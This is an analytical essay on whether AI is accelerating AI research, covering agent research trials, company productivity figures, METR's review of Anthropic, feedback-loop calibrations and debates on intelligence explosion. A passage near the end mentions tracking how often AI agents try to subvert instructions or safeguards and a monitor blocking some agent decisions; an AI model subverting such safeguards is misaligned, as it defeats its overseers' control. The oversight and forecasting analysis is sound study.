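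Checkable work is still important. The speedrun's contributors invented Muon, a method of adjusting a model during training that developers have since widely adopted. Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental, and that ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart. If so, systems that are good only at optimisation could automate much of AI progress. But in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, two rare ideas, one of them the Transformer, produced most of the growth in efficiency up to 2023. Small improvements may be more important now, after years of further work on training methods, but nobody outside the companies has measured their share of progress.

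### Open-ended research

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test AI agents on research that no program can score. In their "shadow evaluation", an agent gets the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the findings, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

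The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One is about how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The other is about detecting when the kind of data a model receives has changed. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and further credits for chips. They could search the web, delegate work to other agents and send their drafts to several AI reviewing tools.

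The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nearly all of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. During the runs, humans only fixed a fault in the agents' software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

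Both papers failed, with the original authors giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents went wrong after getting bad results. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches to its detector, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, a conclusion one of the original authors called "a huge leap".

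The AI reviewers in the agents' own review process noticed many of the same weaknesses and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of starting again, though both agents had more than half of their money left. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked judgement about what good research requires, though some co-authors blame faulty reasoning or a habit of fixating on one approach.

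A check with another model and different software gave a similar result. GPT-5.6 Sol, working on the detector question, spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left for testing the one it chose. It found a real dataset, however, while Opus 4.8 had relied mostly on artificial changes to data.

This is good evidence that an AI system's skill at the engineering in research can differ from its research judgement, but weak evidence about how often that happens. There were only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic has deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

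AI-written papers have done better under ordinary anonymous review. One of three manuscripts from the AI Scientist-v2 system scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. But such reviews are unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A company can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

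Anthropic has tested judgement on a smaller scale. It collected 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and showed Claude models only the work up to that point. Each model proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared the proposal with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

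Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so a score above 50% does not mean that the model has better judgement than the researcher. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If the researcher chose badly one time in ten, a model that won 64% of those comparisons and 20% of the rest would beat the researcher about 24% of the time overall. Its advice could still be valuable if the researcher could tell when to take it. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests that models are improving at such decisions, but the judge was also a Claude model. Choosing one next step is also much easier than recognising after three days that the whole project needs a new approach.

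### People working with AI

At AI companies, people and AI systems do research together, and the combination could be better than either alone. A randomised trial can measure the benefit by randomly assigning when people may use AI, so that the work done with and without it is otherwise alike on average. METR ran such a trial with experienced software developers in 2025 and still cites it as evidence that people can do worse with AI than without it. The trial is now mainly of historical interest because today's coding agents are far more capable than the tools of early 2025.

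In its 2026 follow-up, METR says the effect has become difficult to estimate accurately. Developers who rely on AI may refuse to take on certain tasks without it, and if those are the tasks where AI helps most, a trial will underestimate the benefit. Asking developers how much faster they work avoids this problem, but they tend to overestimate the help they get. METR's own survey gave a figure of around twofold, which METR says to treat with great caution.

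Even a perfect trial with one model would measure only one improvement. To detect compounding, METR or a company would have to repeat the trial with each new generation of models, on research tasks of similar difficulty, and see whether the speed-up grows enough to offset the harder problems that remain.

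## What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies can observe the feedback loop in their daily work, across many projects and several generations of models. Their figures cover far more real research than any controlled test. But they are harder to interpret, because staff, chips and models all change at once and each company decides what to publish.

### Code written by AI

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026. Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The company's leaders have publicly given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may be slightly low, because Anthropic cannot trace every line Claude wrote, and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines.

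Earlier claims varied just as much with how the code was counted. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny said AI wrote all of his code, while a company spokesperson gave a figure of 70% to 90% for the whole company. According to press reports in 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that AI wrote 90% of the company's code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argued that this was untrue at the time.

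Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose an engineer went from 100 lines a day to 800, and Claude wrote 80% of the 800. The other 160 lines would be more than the engineer's output in 2024. Claude's share of the code therefore does not measure how much more work gets done, and an 80% share does not mean that people do only a fifth of the coding they used to do.

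The number of lines is also a poor measure of productivity, because a careless programmer may write 200 lines to solve a problem that a careful one solves in 20. Anthropic says that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the real gain. Some of the additional code does work that people would never have started. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes made the product more reliable, but they did not save Anthropic four years of labour, since nobody would have spent that long on them.

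### Staff estimates of their own productivity

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees in its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so it excluded work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

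By the autumn, Anthropic employees' estimates of their productivity gains were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's most capable internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. The new figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, so it is weaker evidence than the March survey. People who find a new model especially useful may also be more likely to use it and to answer questions about it.

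These opinions can strongly influence a company's conclusions. In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could easily automate the work of its entry-level researchers. The model scored near the maximum on most relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

### Work that AI leads

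Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Anthropic examines internal work records, including Slack messages, and rates the work on a scale from Epoch AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the main levels. At level 0, AI has no part in the work. At level 3, it "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it is fully autonomous.

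Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%. Anthropic rated none of the work as fully autonomous. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, full autonomy would require an AI system to find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution without people.

Because the index has sharp boundaries between levels, a rise from 1% to 26% may reflect much less than a 26-fold increase in what Claude contributes. If Claude went from doing 45% of each of many similar tasks to doing 55%, all of them could move up to "leads" at once. The rating is also uncertain. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

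The index also does not measure speed. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also speeds up work it collaborates on, or smaller, because supervising it takes time.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. The word "intern" suggests more independence than the data support. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

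Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 announcement of GPT-5.6, which reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI models for internal coding rose a hundredfold over six months. A share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. A rise from 0.01% to 1% and one from 0.5% to 50% would both fit, and they would mean very different things for research. The increase is good evidence that OpenAI considers its coding agents worth the computing power they use, but it doesn't measure how much the company benefits from them.

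### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

A gain in code output can shrink at each of three steps, because code is only one product of a researcher's work, researchers are only one input to research, and better algorithms are only one source of more capable models. The table shows the gain after each step under simple assumptions.

| Quantity | Gain | Where the number comes from |
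|---|---|---|
| Lines of code per engineer | 8 times | Anthropic's records |
| Output per researcher | 4 times | Anthropic's staff survey |
| Total research effort | 1.6 times | Staff supply a third of research effort; computing power supplies the rest and stays the same |
| Pace of algorithmic progress | 1.3 times | λ is 0.6, as in the earlier examples |
| Pace of capability growth | 1.1 times | Before the gain, efficiency tripled each year; training computation grows 4.5-fold a year throughout |

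The third row uses an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If effort depends on labour to the power of one third, four times the labour gives 4^(1/3), or about 1.6 times the effort. The gain shrinks further because researchers duplicate one another's work and because growing computing budgets already accounted for over half of the growth in effective compute.

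None of these assumptions is reliable enough for a forecast. The true gain in research effort would be larger if AI researchers could manage with fewer experiments, and smaller if people spent their extra time checking AI's work. At Anthropic, human review has already become a bottleneck as Claude has produced more code. Staff working with the models also come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

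### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues published the calibration behind their 15% threshold and 9% estimate in September 2026. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

return to research × research effort per unit of capability × capability per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is about 1 if algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, as they assume.

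They estimate the third factor by comparing models' ECI scores with the computation used to train them. Multiplying the computation by about 2.72, the base of natural logarithms, adds roughly 6.5 points. If better algorithms have the same effect as more computation, doubling their efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

That leaves the second factor, on which Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence. They therefore calculate how large it would have to be:

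1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) = about 0.15

Each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

For comparison, they take the fourfold gain from Anthropic's staff survey. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering at all. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives:

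ln(4) ÷ 16 = about 0.09

The observed gain is therefore about 9% per point, and the strength of the loop is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56, which is below the threshold of 1. Research effort would have had to rise about 12-fold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

Changing one assumption at a time shows how fragile the comparison is:

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Gain observed per point |
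|---|---|---|
| Values of Cunningham and colleagues | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Efficiency only doubles each year | 24% | 9% |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year | 23% | 9% |
| Better algorithms add half as many points as more computation | 31% | 9% |
| The true productivity gain is twofold | 15% | 4% |
| Staff supply a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| Productivity doubled over the last 4 points alone | 15% | 17% over those points |

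Two rows of the table reverse the result. The threshold drops below the observed gain if efficiency grows more than about sevenfold a year, and the highest estimate discussed earlier was tenfold. The last row concerns timing, since an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think each point probably adds more to research now than it used to.

Other errors would make the loop weaker than it looks. Staff probably overestimate their gains, and their labour is only part of research effort. The calculation also combines a productivity gain from Mythos Preview with the ECI score of Opus 4.8, so the 9% would change if the two models' scores differ. Efficiency gains may not act like additional computation, given evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that the best-known improvements depend on scale. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, call the calibration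 "very loose" and a first draft.

The newer claim of a twelvefold gain gives a rough test of whether the feedback loop has strengthened. Reported staff productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the latest internal model. That doubling would reach the 15% threshold if the latest model scores less than about 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5, the reports are accurate, and research effort rises as much as staff productivity. If staff supply only a third of the research effort, the doubling would fall far short.

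The missing factor can also be estimated from spending. An older study of the trade-off between training larger models and running them for longer implies that an AI worker one ECI point better is as useful as 1.16 to 1.35 of the previous ones. If AI labour accounts for a tenth of a company's research spending, and the company divides its spending sensibly, one more point raises research effort by only 1.5% to 3%. For one point to raise research effort by 15%, AI labour would have to account for at least half of research spending. The missing level behind OpenAI's hundredfold increase is therefore important, because nobody outside the companies knows how close they are to half.

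### Has capability growth sped up?

A strong feedback loop should be visible in the models' capabilities. On the ECI, each doubling of effective compute adds about the same number of points, so a straight line over time means that effective compute is growing exponentially. Faster-than-exponential growth would bend the line upwards.

Progress in publicly released models has sped up once in recent years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. A later Epoch analysis with data up to September 2026 gives 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster pace has held without clearly increasing again. AI research assistants are very unlikely to have caused the 2024 change, because Claude wrote almost none of Anthropic's code then.

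A single strong model is not enough to show a new acceleration in AI progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd pointed out that an unusually large increase in training computation could produce the same jump in capability, and that companies could not keep repeating such increases. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

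METR then examined the question from inside Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing the scores of released and unreleased models, data on training computation and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published its findings on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

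The main result is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause this, which answers Todd's main worry. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, scores would have grown about 1.2 times as fast as before without it, so AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6.

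The unreleased models are important to this result. Anthropic completed training runs for three of them between July and October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with otherwise steady progress, but that this reading is hard to defend once the internal models are included. According to the same post, Anthropic had estimated in its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that the speed-up was at least 1.5 times.

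The size of the acceleration is much less certain than the headline figure suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers the result to 1.4 times. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, on which AI has improved especially quickly.

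The result is also hard to explain with the simple model in the first table. If training computation kept growing at the same rate, algorithmic progress would have to become about three times as fast for capability to grow 1.9 times as fast. In that model, even a real twelvefold gain in staff productivity would make algorithmic progress only 1.6 times as fast. AI may be contributing in ways the model leaves out, such as by choosing better experiments or producing better training data. Or Anthropic's index may be rising faster than its models' general ability.

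Outsiders cannot settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing what drives the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research.

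An outside review with access to unreleased models is still much better evidence than statistics a company selects about itself. It makes a recent acceleration at Anthropic likely, but it does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because the supply of computing power was still growing. METR also looked for bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year and found no significant ones.

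The finding is also relevant to Anthropic's safety policy, which includes an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

### Naam's case against an explosion

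In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, written before METR's assessment, the futurist Ramez Naam argued that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is to sustain itself. If the strength needed is set at 1, his estimate puts the current strength between 0.1 and 0.2, well below the 0.56 in Cunningham and colleagues' main calibration. Their figure would fall to 0.19, within Naam's range, if staff were assumed to supply only a third of research effort.

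*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, on the blog Noahpinion, summarizes Naam's argument. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. Because of diminishing returns, each increase in capability speeds up research by less than the last, and faster progress needs exponentially more money and computing power. There was also no sign, when Naam wrote, that AI progress had accelerated. In a later post, he argued that large groups of AI agents working together are less effective than many people believe.

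METR's finding weakens the last point in the original post. Even a loop too weak to sustain itself makes other growth faster, because each gain produces a smaller further gain. With a strength of 0.5, an initial gain of 1 leads to another of 0.5, then 0.25 and so on, for a total of 2. In the simple model, steadily growing budgets would eventually produce algorithmic progress twice as fast as without the loop. At Naam's estimate of 0.1 to 0.2, progress would be only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. If AI has made progress at Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, the loop is probably stronger than he estimated, but it could still be well below the threshold for sustaining itself.

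His argument about cost is stronger. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find that AI progress has sped up while each unit of it has become more expensive. They conclude from a model of the loop that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. As the history of computer chips shows, this does not rule out acceleration if AI labour grows quickly enough. But a company may have bought a year of faster progress with a much larger budget, so that year is weak evidence about what would happen once budgets stopped growing.

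The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies to the sceptics by comparing AI research to mathematics. In 2023, language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by his account one recently solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research, like mathematics, rewards great persistence in working through easy discoveries that people have missed. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that AI will stay bad at a task it does badly now. But unlike most mathematics, AI research also depends on experiments that take time.

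### What companies could publish

Most of these disagreements are about numbers that AI companies already have or could collect. Cunningham and colleagues would most like to know how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the companies. With that number, they could replace the return to research that they now assume. Changing that assumption alone can reverse the result of their calibration.

They also ask how companies divide their research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI models. These shares would show how much a gain in staff productivity adds to total research effort, and whether AI labour is anywhere near half of the total. Third, they ask for direct measures of AI's contribution, such as the share of technical advances that AI produced. This would be more informative than the share of code, which gives a thousand routine lines more weight than one important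 idea. To measure the missing factor in the calibration, a company could randomly give some teams a newer model and others an older one, and compare how much research they complete.

Other proposed measures track whether people can still oversee the work. They include how researchers divide their time and how often AI systems try to subvert their instructions or safeguards. Anthropic published some figures of this kind along with its automation index. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development. Anthropic cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure of safety effort, since some safety research needs a lot of human time and little computing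 power.

Anthropic wants other companies to publish comparable figures regularly. A common method would matter as much as the figures, because each company can now choose its own definition of "leads" or "intern". Commercial secrecy is a harder problem, since competitors could also use figures on which kind of research AI speeds up most. Independent reviewers can partly solve this by examining the data in private, as METR did. McCandlish has said Anthropic will also publish its own analysis of how fast its AI is progressing.

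## Comparing animals, people and programs

Company records show how quickly AI systems improve on their predecessors, but not how much two minds can differ in intelligence. We can study that only by looking at existing differences, such as those between people and chimpanzees or between chess players and chess programs.

In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky argued that people misjudge differences in intelligence because they deal socially only with other people. In everyday life, intelligence seems to run from the "village idiot" to Albert Einstein. Yudkowsky draws a longer line, with a mouse and a chimpanzee near the left end, the village idiot and Einstein close together just to their right, and a lot of empty space beyond. If this picture is correct, an AI could pass through the whole human range soon after entering it and then go much further.

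### Evidence for a narrow human range

Part of Yudkowsky's evidence that the village idiot's mind is close to Einstein's is that their brains have the same parts, including a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. But a reader of the original post at Overcoming Bias pointed out that a mouse has these parts too, so sharing them cannot show that two minds are close.

His genetic argument, from *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), is better. The paper was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. If a new mental ability needs ten genes and half the population carries each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the genes strongly. Complex abilities therefore have to be nearly universal in a species, and Einstein cannot have had a whole mental faculty that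 other people lacked. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their genetic material, but their last common ancestor lived some 6 million years ago, which is long enough for whole new abilities to evolve.

Yudkowsky also points to what each species has achieved. People have walked on the Moon, and even the smartest chimpanzees do not build rockets.

All of this is good evidence that human brains are alike in design, but similar designs can perform very differently, just as a car with a blocked fuel line won't run even though it is almost identical to one that does.

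### What the growth of the brain implies

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky tried to work out from human evolution whether larger brains bring diminishing returns. His argument has five steps:

1. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if size were all that mattered, human intelligence would probably have evolved much faster than it did. Most of the difference must lie in how the brain works, which Yudkowsky calls its algorithms.
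2. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and the body could spend that energy on something else, such as the immune system. In a species that has roughly settled into its way of life, a little more energy should bring about the same benefit wherever it goes.
3. Now suppose that a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy. If more thinking were hardly useful, or more neurons hardly improved thinking, the brain would shrink and the body would spend the savings elsewhere.
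4. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, and used more energy.
5. Better algorithms must therefore have made additional brain tissue more valuable. More neurons produced significantly more thinking, and more thinking helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.

Human evolution counts against the view that each further step in intelligence takes exponentially more hardware. Human intelligence developed over about five million years through better algorithms and a fourfold increase in brain size. If that view were right, it might have taken a hundredfold increase.

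It does not give a number for the returns. Yudkowsky notes that the width of the birth canal may have limited brain size, although Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, which suggests the limit was not strict. Returns may also have levelled off recently. Among people today, brain size correlates with IQ at only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition could explain part of that.

Yudkowsky also sees no sign that evolution needed ten times as long for each improvement in our ancestors' brains. If constant selection pressure produced steady gains, he argues, a mind that put more effort into improving itself as it got smarter would improve faster and faster. But time is a poor measure of effort here, as it is in research. Yudkowsky thinks selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period, which would mean that later improvements took more selection than their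 timing suggests. He argues that correcting for this leaves his conclusion roughly intact. A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows whether the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* was as large as the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans.

### Apes, children and puzzle boxes

Culture may explain much of the human lead. People learn from one another and build on what earlier generations knew, so a modern engineer uses thousands of years of other people's discoveries. Kremer's history of isolated regions illustrates how much this matters, since the Tasmanians of 1500 had much simpler technology than people in the Old World, although they were the same species.

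To look for the origin of this difference, Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tasks to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, the children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on physical tasks, while the children beat both ape species on social tasks. Although a child of that age already has a brain more than twice as large as an adult chimpanzee's, the larger brain gave the children no clear advantage on the physical tasks.

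Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons. They were surprised to find results largely comparable to those of apes, which have much larger brains. Either brain size matters little for these skills or the tests are too crude to detect its effect. The children were also far from fully grown, and an adult would have done better.

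In another experiment, Dean and colleagues tested whether groups can build on a discovery. They gave a puzzle box to groups of preschool children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. Longer sequences of actions released better rewards, according to *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture*. Solutions with several steps spread among the children but not among the chimpanzees or the monkeys. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* reports that the children often taught and imitated one another and shared rewards, which the researchers did not see in the other species.

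Chimpanzees are capable of this kind of learning, however. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* describes an experiment in which two groups of chimpanzees had three months with a device that released food after a sequence of actions. None of them worked it out. The researchers then trained one member of each group, and others learned the skill when they were with the trained chimpanzee.

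But chimpanzees are slow to replace a method that works. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* reports that most kept using a laborious technique after watching a companion use a better one. Most switched only when the researchers made the old technique much less efficient. Christophe Boesch, who has studied wild chimpanzees for over 30 years, believes they have built up some of their methods for cracking nuts and extracting honey over generations. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* notes that he infers this history from differences between sites, and that any progress is minimal by human standards.

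Together, these experiments make it likely that people's ability to pass on knowledge accounts for a large part of their lead. They cannot show how large this part is, because the ability to teach and imitate also depends on the brain.

### How much credit does the individual brain deserve?

If larger populations and shared knowledge, including writing, produced most of humans' lead over chimpanzees, better brains produced only the rest. A better individual mind might then gain much less over people than people gained over chimpanzees. Yudkowsky sets out this objection at length in the 2013 paper. Learning to accumulate knowledge may also have been a one-time gain, which an AI could not repeat because people can already do it.

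In a simplified version of his example, a civilisation's progress depends on the largest body of thinking that its members combine. A hundred million individuals who share nothing get no further than one of them could alone. A thousand individuals who each share 1% of their thinking combine ten individuals' worth, so they do better than the hundred million. Starting to share therefore makes an enormous difference. But perfect sharing might not make up for small numbers, because a thousand individuals who share everything combine only a thousand individuals' worth of thinking, while a hundred million who share 1% combine a million.

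Yudkowsky first replies that brains and culture cannot be separated so neatly. He thinks that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. He also asks why such large gains followed the printing press if speech and writing had already brought most of the benefit of sharing knowledge.

Another version of the objection is that people crossed a threshold of generality and can now understand anything that is understandable. Yudkowsky answers that some people cannot learn linear algebra however hard they try. With unlimited time and paper, such a person could work through a simulation of John von Neumann's brain by hand, but would still not understand linear algebra.

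He accepts that our ancestors crossed important thresholds, but he doubts that such a young species has already crossed all of them. This is a good reason not to treat the human level as a natural maximum, but it does not establish how much a mind would gain by crossing the next threshold, or whether AI is close to one.

### Chollet's objection

The AI researcher François Chollet took the cultural explanation further in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argues that intelligence always depends on a body, an upbringing, an environment and a particular kind of problem. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. On this view, improving the brain alone would do little to increase intelligence, just as speeding up one conveyor belt does little to increase a factory's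 output.

Chollet adds that people with exceptionally high IQs do not have exceptional power over the world, as they would if their brains were the main limit on what they could do. He thinks that civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, and that no single AI will be able to design a better one by itself.

In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky applies these arguments to chimpanzees. A chimpanzee also depends on its body and surroundings, but this did not prevent another species from becoming far more capable. He also thinks the achievements of the smartest people set no upper limit for machines, since all human brains are so similar. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without human games. It played against itself for three days and surpassed everything people had learned about Go.

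AlphaGo Zero shows that a single system can sometimes outdo the accumulated knowledge of a civilisation. But Go is an unusually favourable case because the rules are the whole environment, so a program can gain experience as fast as its chips can simulate games. A biologist who wants to know whether a drug works has to wait to see how patients respond. Yudkowsky replies that an AI may need some experience without needing a lot, and that it might learn in three days what takes a person decades. The disagreement is therefore about how much new experience each problem requires, which surely differs between mathematics and medicine.

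He also uses a chess match to question how well human minds combine. In 1999, the world champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum with help from four strong players. Many human brains working together can therefore lose to one slightly better brain, which suggests that a civilisation's advantage over one mind is smaller than its population implies.

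In an interview for the AI Podcast, Chollet accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but expects each improvement to turn some other part of the system into the bottleneck. He has since argued that intelligence has an upper bound. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a post in which Chollet describes intelligence as the efficiency with which a mind turns experience into general understanding. He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, which eventually makes hardly any difference. Towell takes him to mean that people are already near this limit, and that they can mostly match machines' better memory by using notebooks and computers.

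Towell objects that a notebook can hold 500 variables, but its owner can think about only around seven at once. People spent decades trying to predict a protein's shape, a problem in which thousands of parts affect one another, before the AI system AlphaFold solved it. This is a convincing example of a problem for which human minds are far from ideal. But AlphaFold does only this kind of work, so its success doesn't show how far a more general mind could surpass people.

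### How wide is the human range?

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander found Yudkowsky's picture convincing until he looked at how computers had actually improved. In his Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), he writes that the picture seems to predict that if AI took ten years to go from a mouse's level to a chimpanzee's, it might reach an average person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day.

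Progress in games followed a different pattern. Alexander cites the researcher Katja Grace, who found that chess programs took about fifty years to progress from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Go programs took about twenty. In 1997, the best Go program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it a large head start. In March 2016, AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Progress was much faster at the end, since no program had beaten a professional in an even game as late as September 2015.

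Alexander considers several explanations:

- Harmful mutations may spread people out without telling us how hard it is to build a better brain. Breaking a random part makes most machines worse, but this doesn't mean that adding a part would make them better. This is Grace's own suggestion.
- Human brains did not evolve for chess. A beginner may be using only a tiny part of her brain's power on the game, while a master has learned to use much more of it.
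- Programs may be far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, so that their average stays within the human range for a long time.
- The human range may really be enormous. If a mouse scored 10 on some scale for all animals, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50 and Einstein 200, a program that improved steadily would spend most of its time between the last two.

The third explanation fits current AI research agents well. In Kirgis and colleagues' test, the agents did all the engineering but failed at judging what their results were worth. Alexander doubts this explanation is enough, because he finds it surprising that very high and very low abilities would so often average out to a human level.

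He offers some rough evidence for the fourth from brain volume. In a sample of 46 men, the largest brain was 1,500 cubic centimetres and the smallest 1,050, a difference of 450. Chimpanzee brains measure 275 to 500 cubic centimetres, so the smallest human brain in the sample was 550 to 775 larger. The second difference is bigger than the first, but not hugely so. However, brain size is only weakly linked to IQ, so volume is a poor guide to the range of human ability.

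The time a program takes to cross the human range also depends on who is improving it and how. The fifty years in chess depended on how fast programmers and computer hardware improved, as well as on the distance between a beginner and a champion. AlphaGo Zero crossed the human range in Go within three days of training, but researchers had first spent decades learning how to build such a program. Grace's history is therefore strong evidence that AI need not cross the human range quickly, but much weaker evidence that the range is wide in any absolute sense.

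### What a rating gap means

Chess has a better measure of ability than most activities. The Elo rating system gives each player a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts their results:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score per game | Ratio of playing strength |
|---|---|---|
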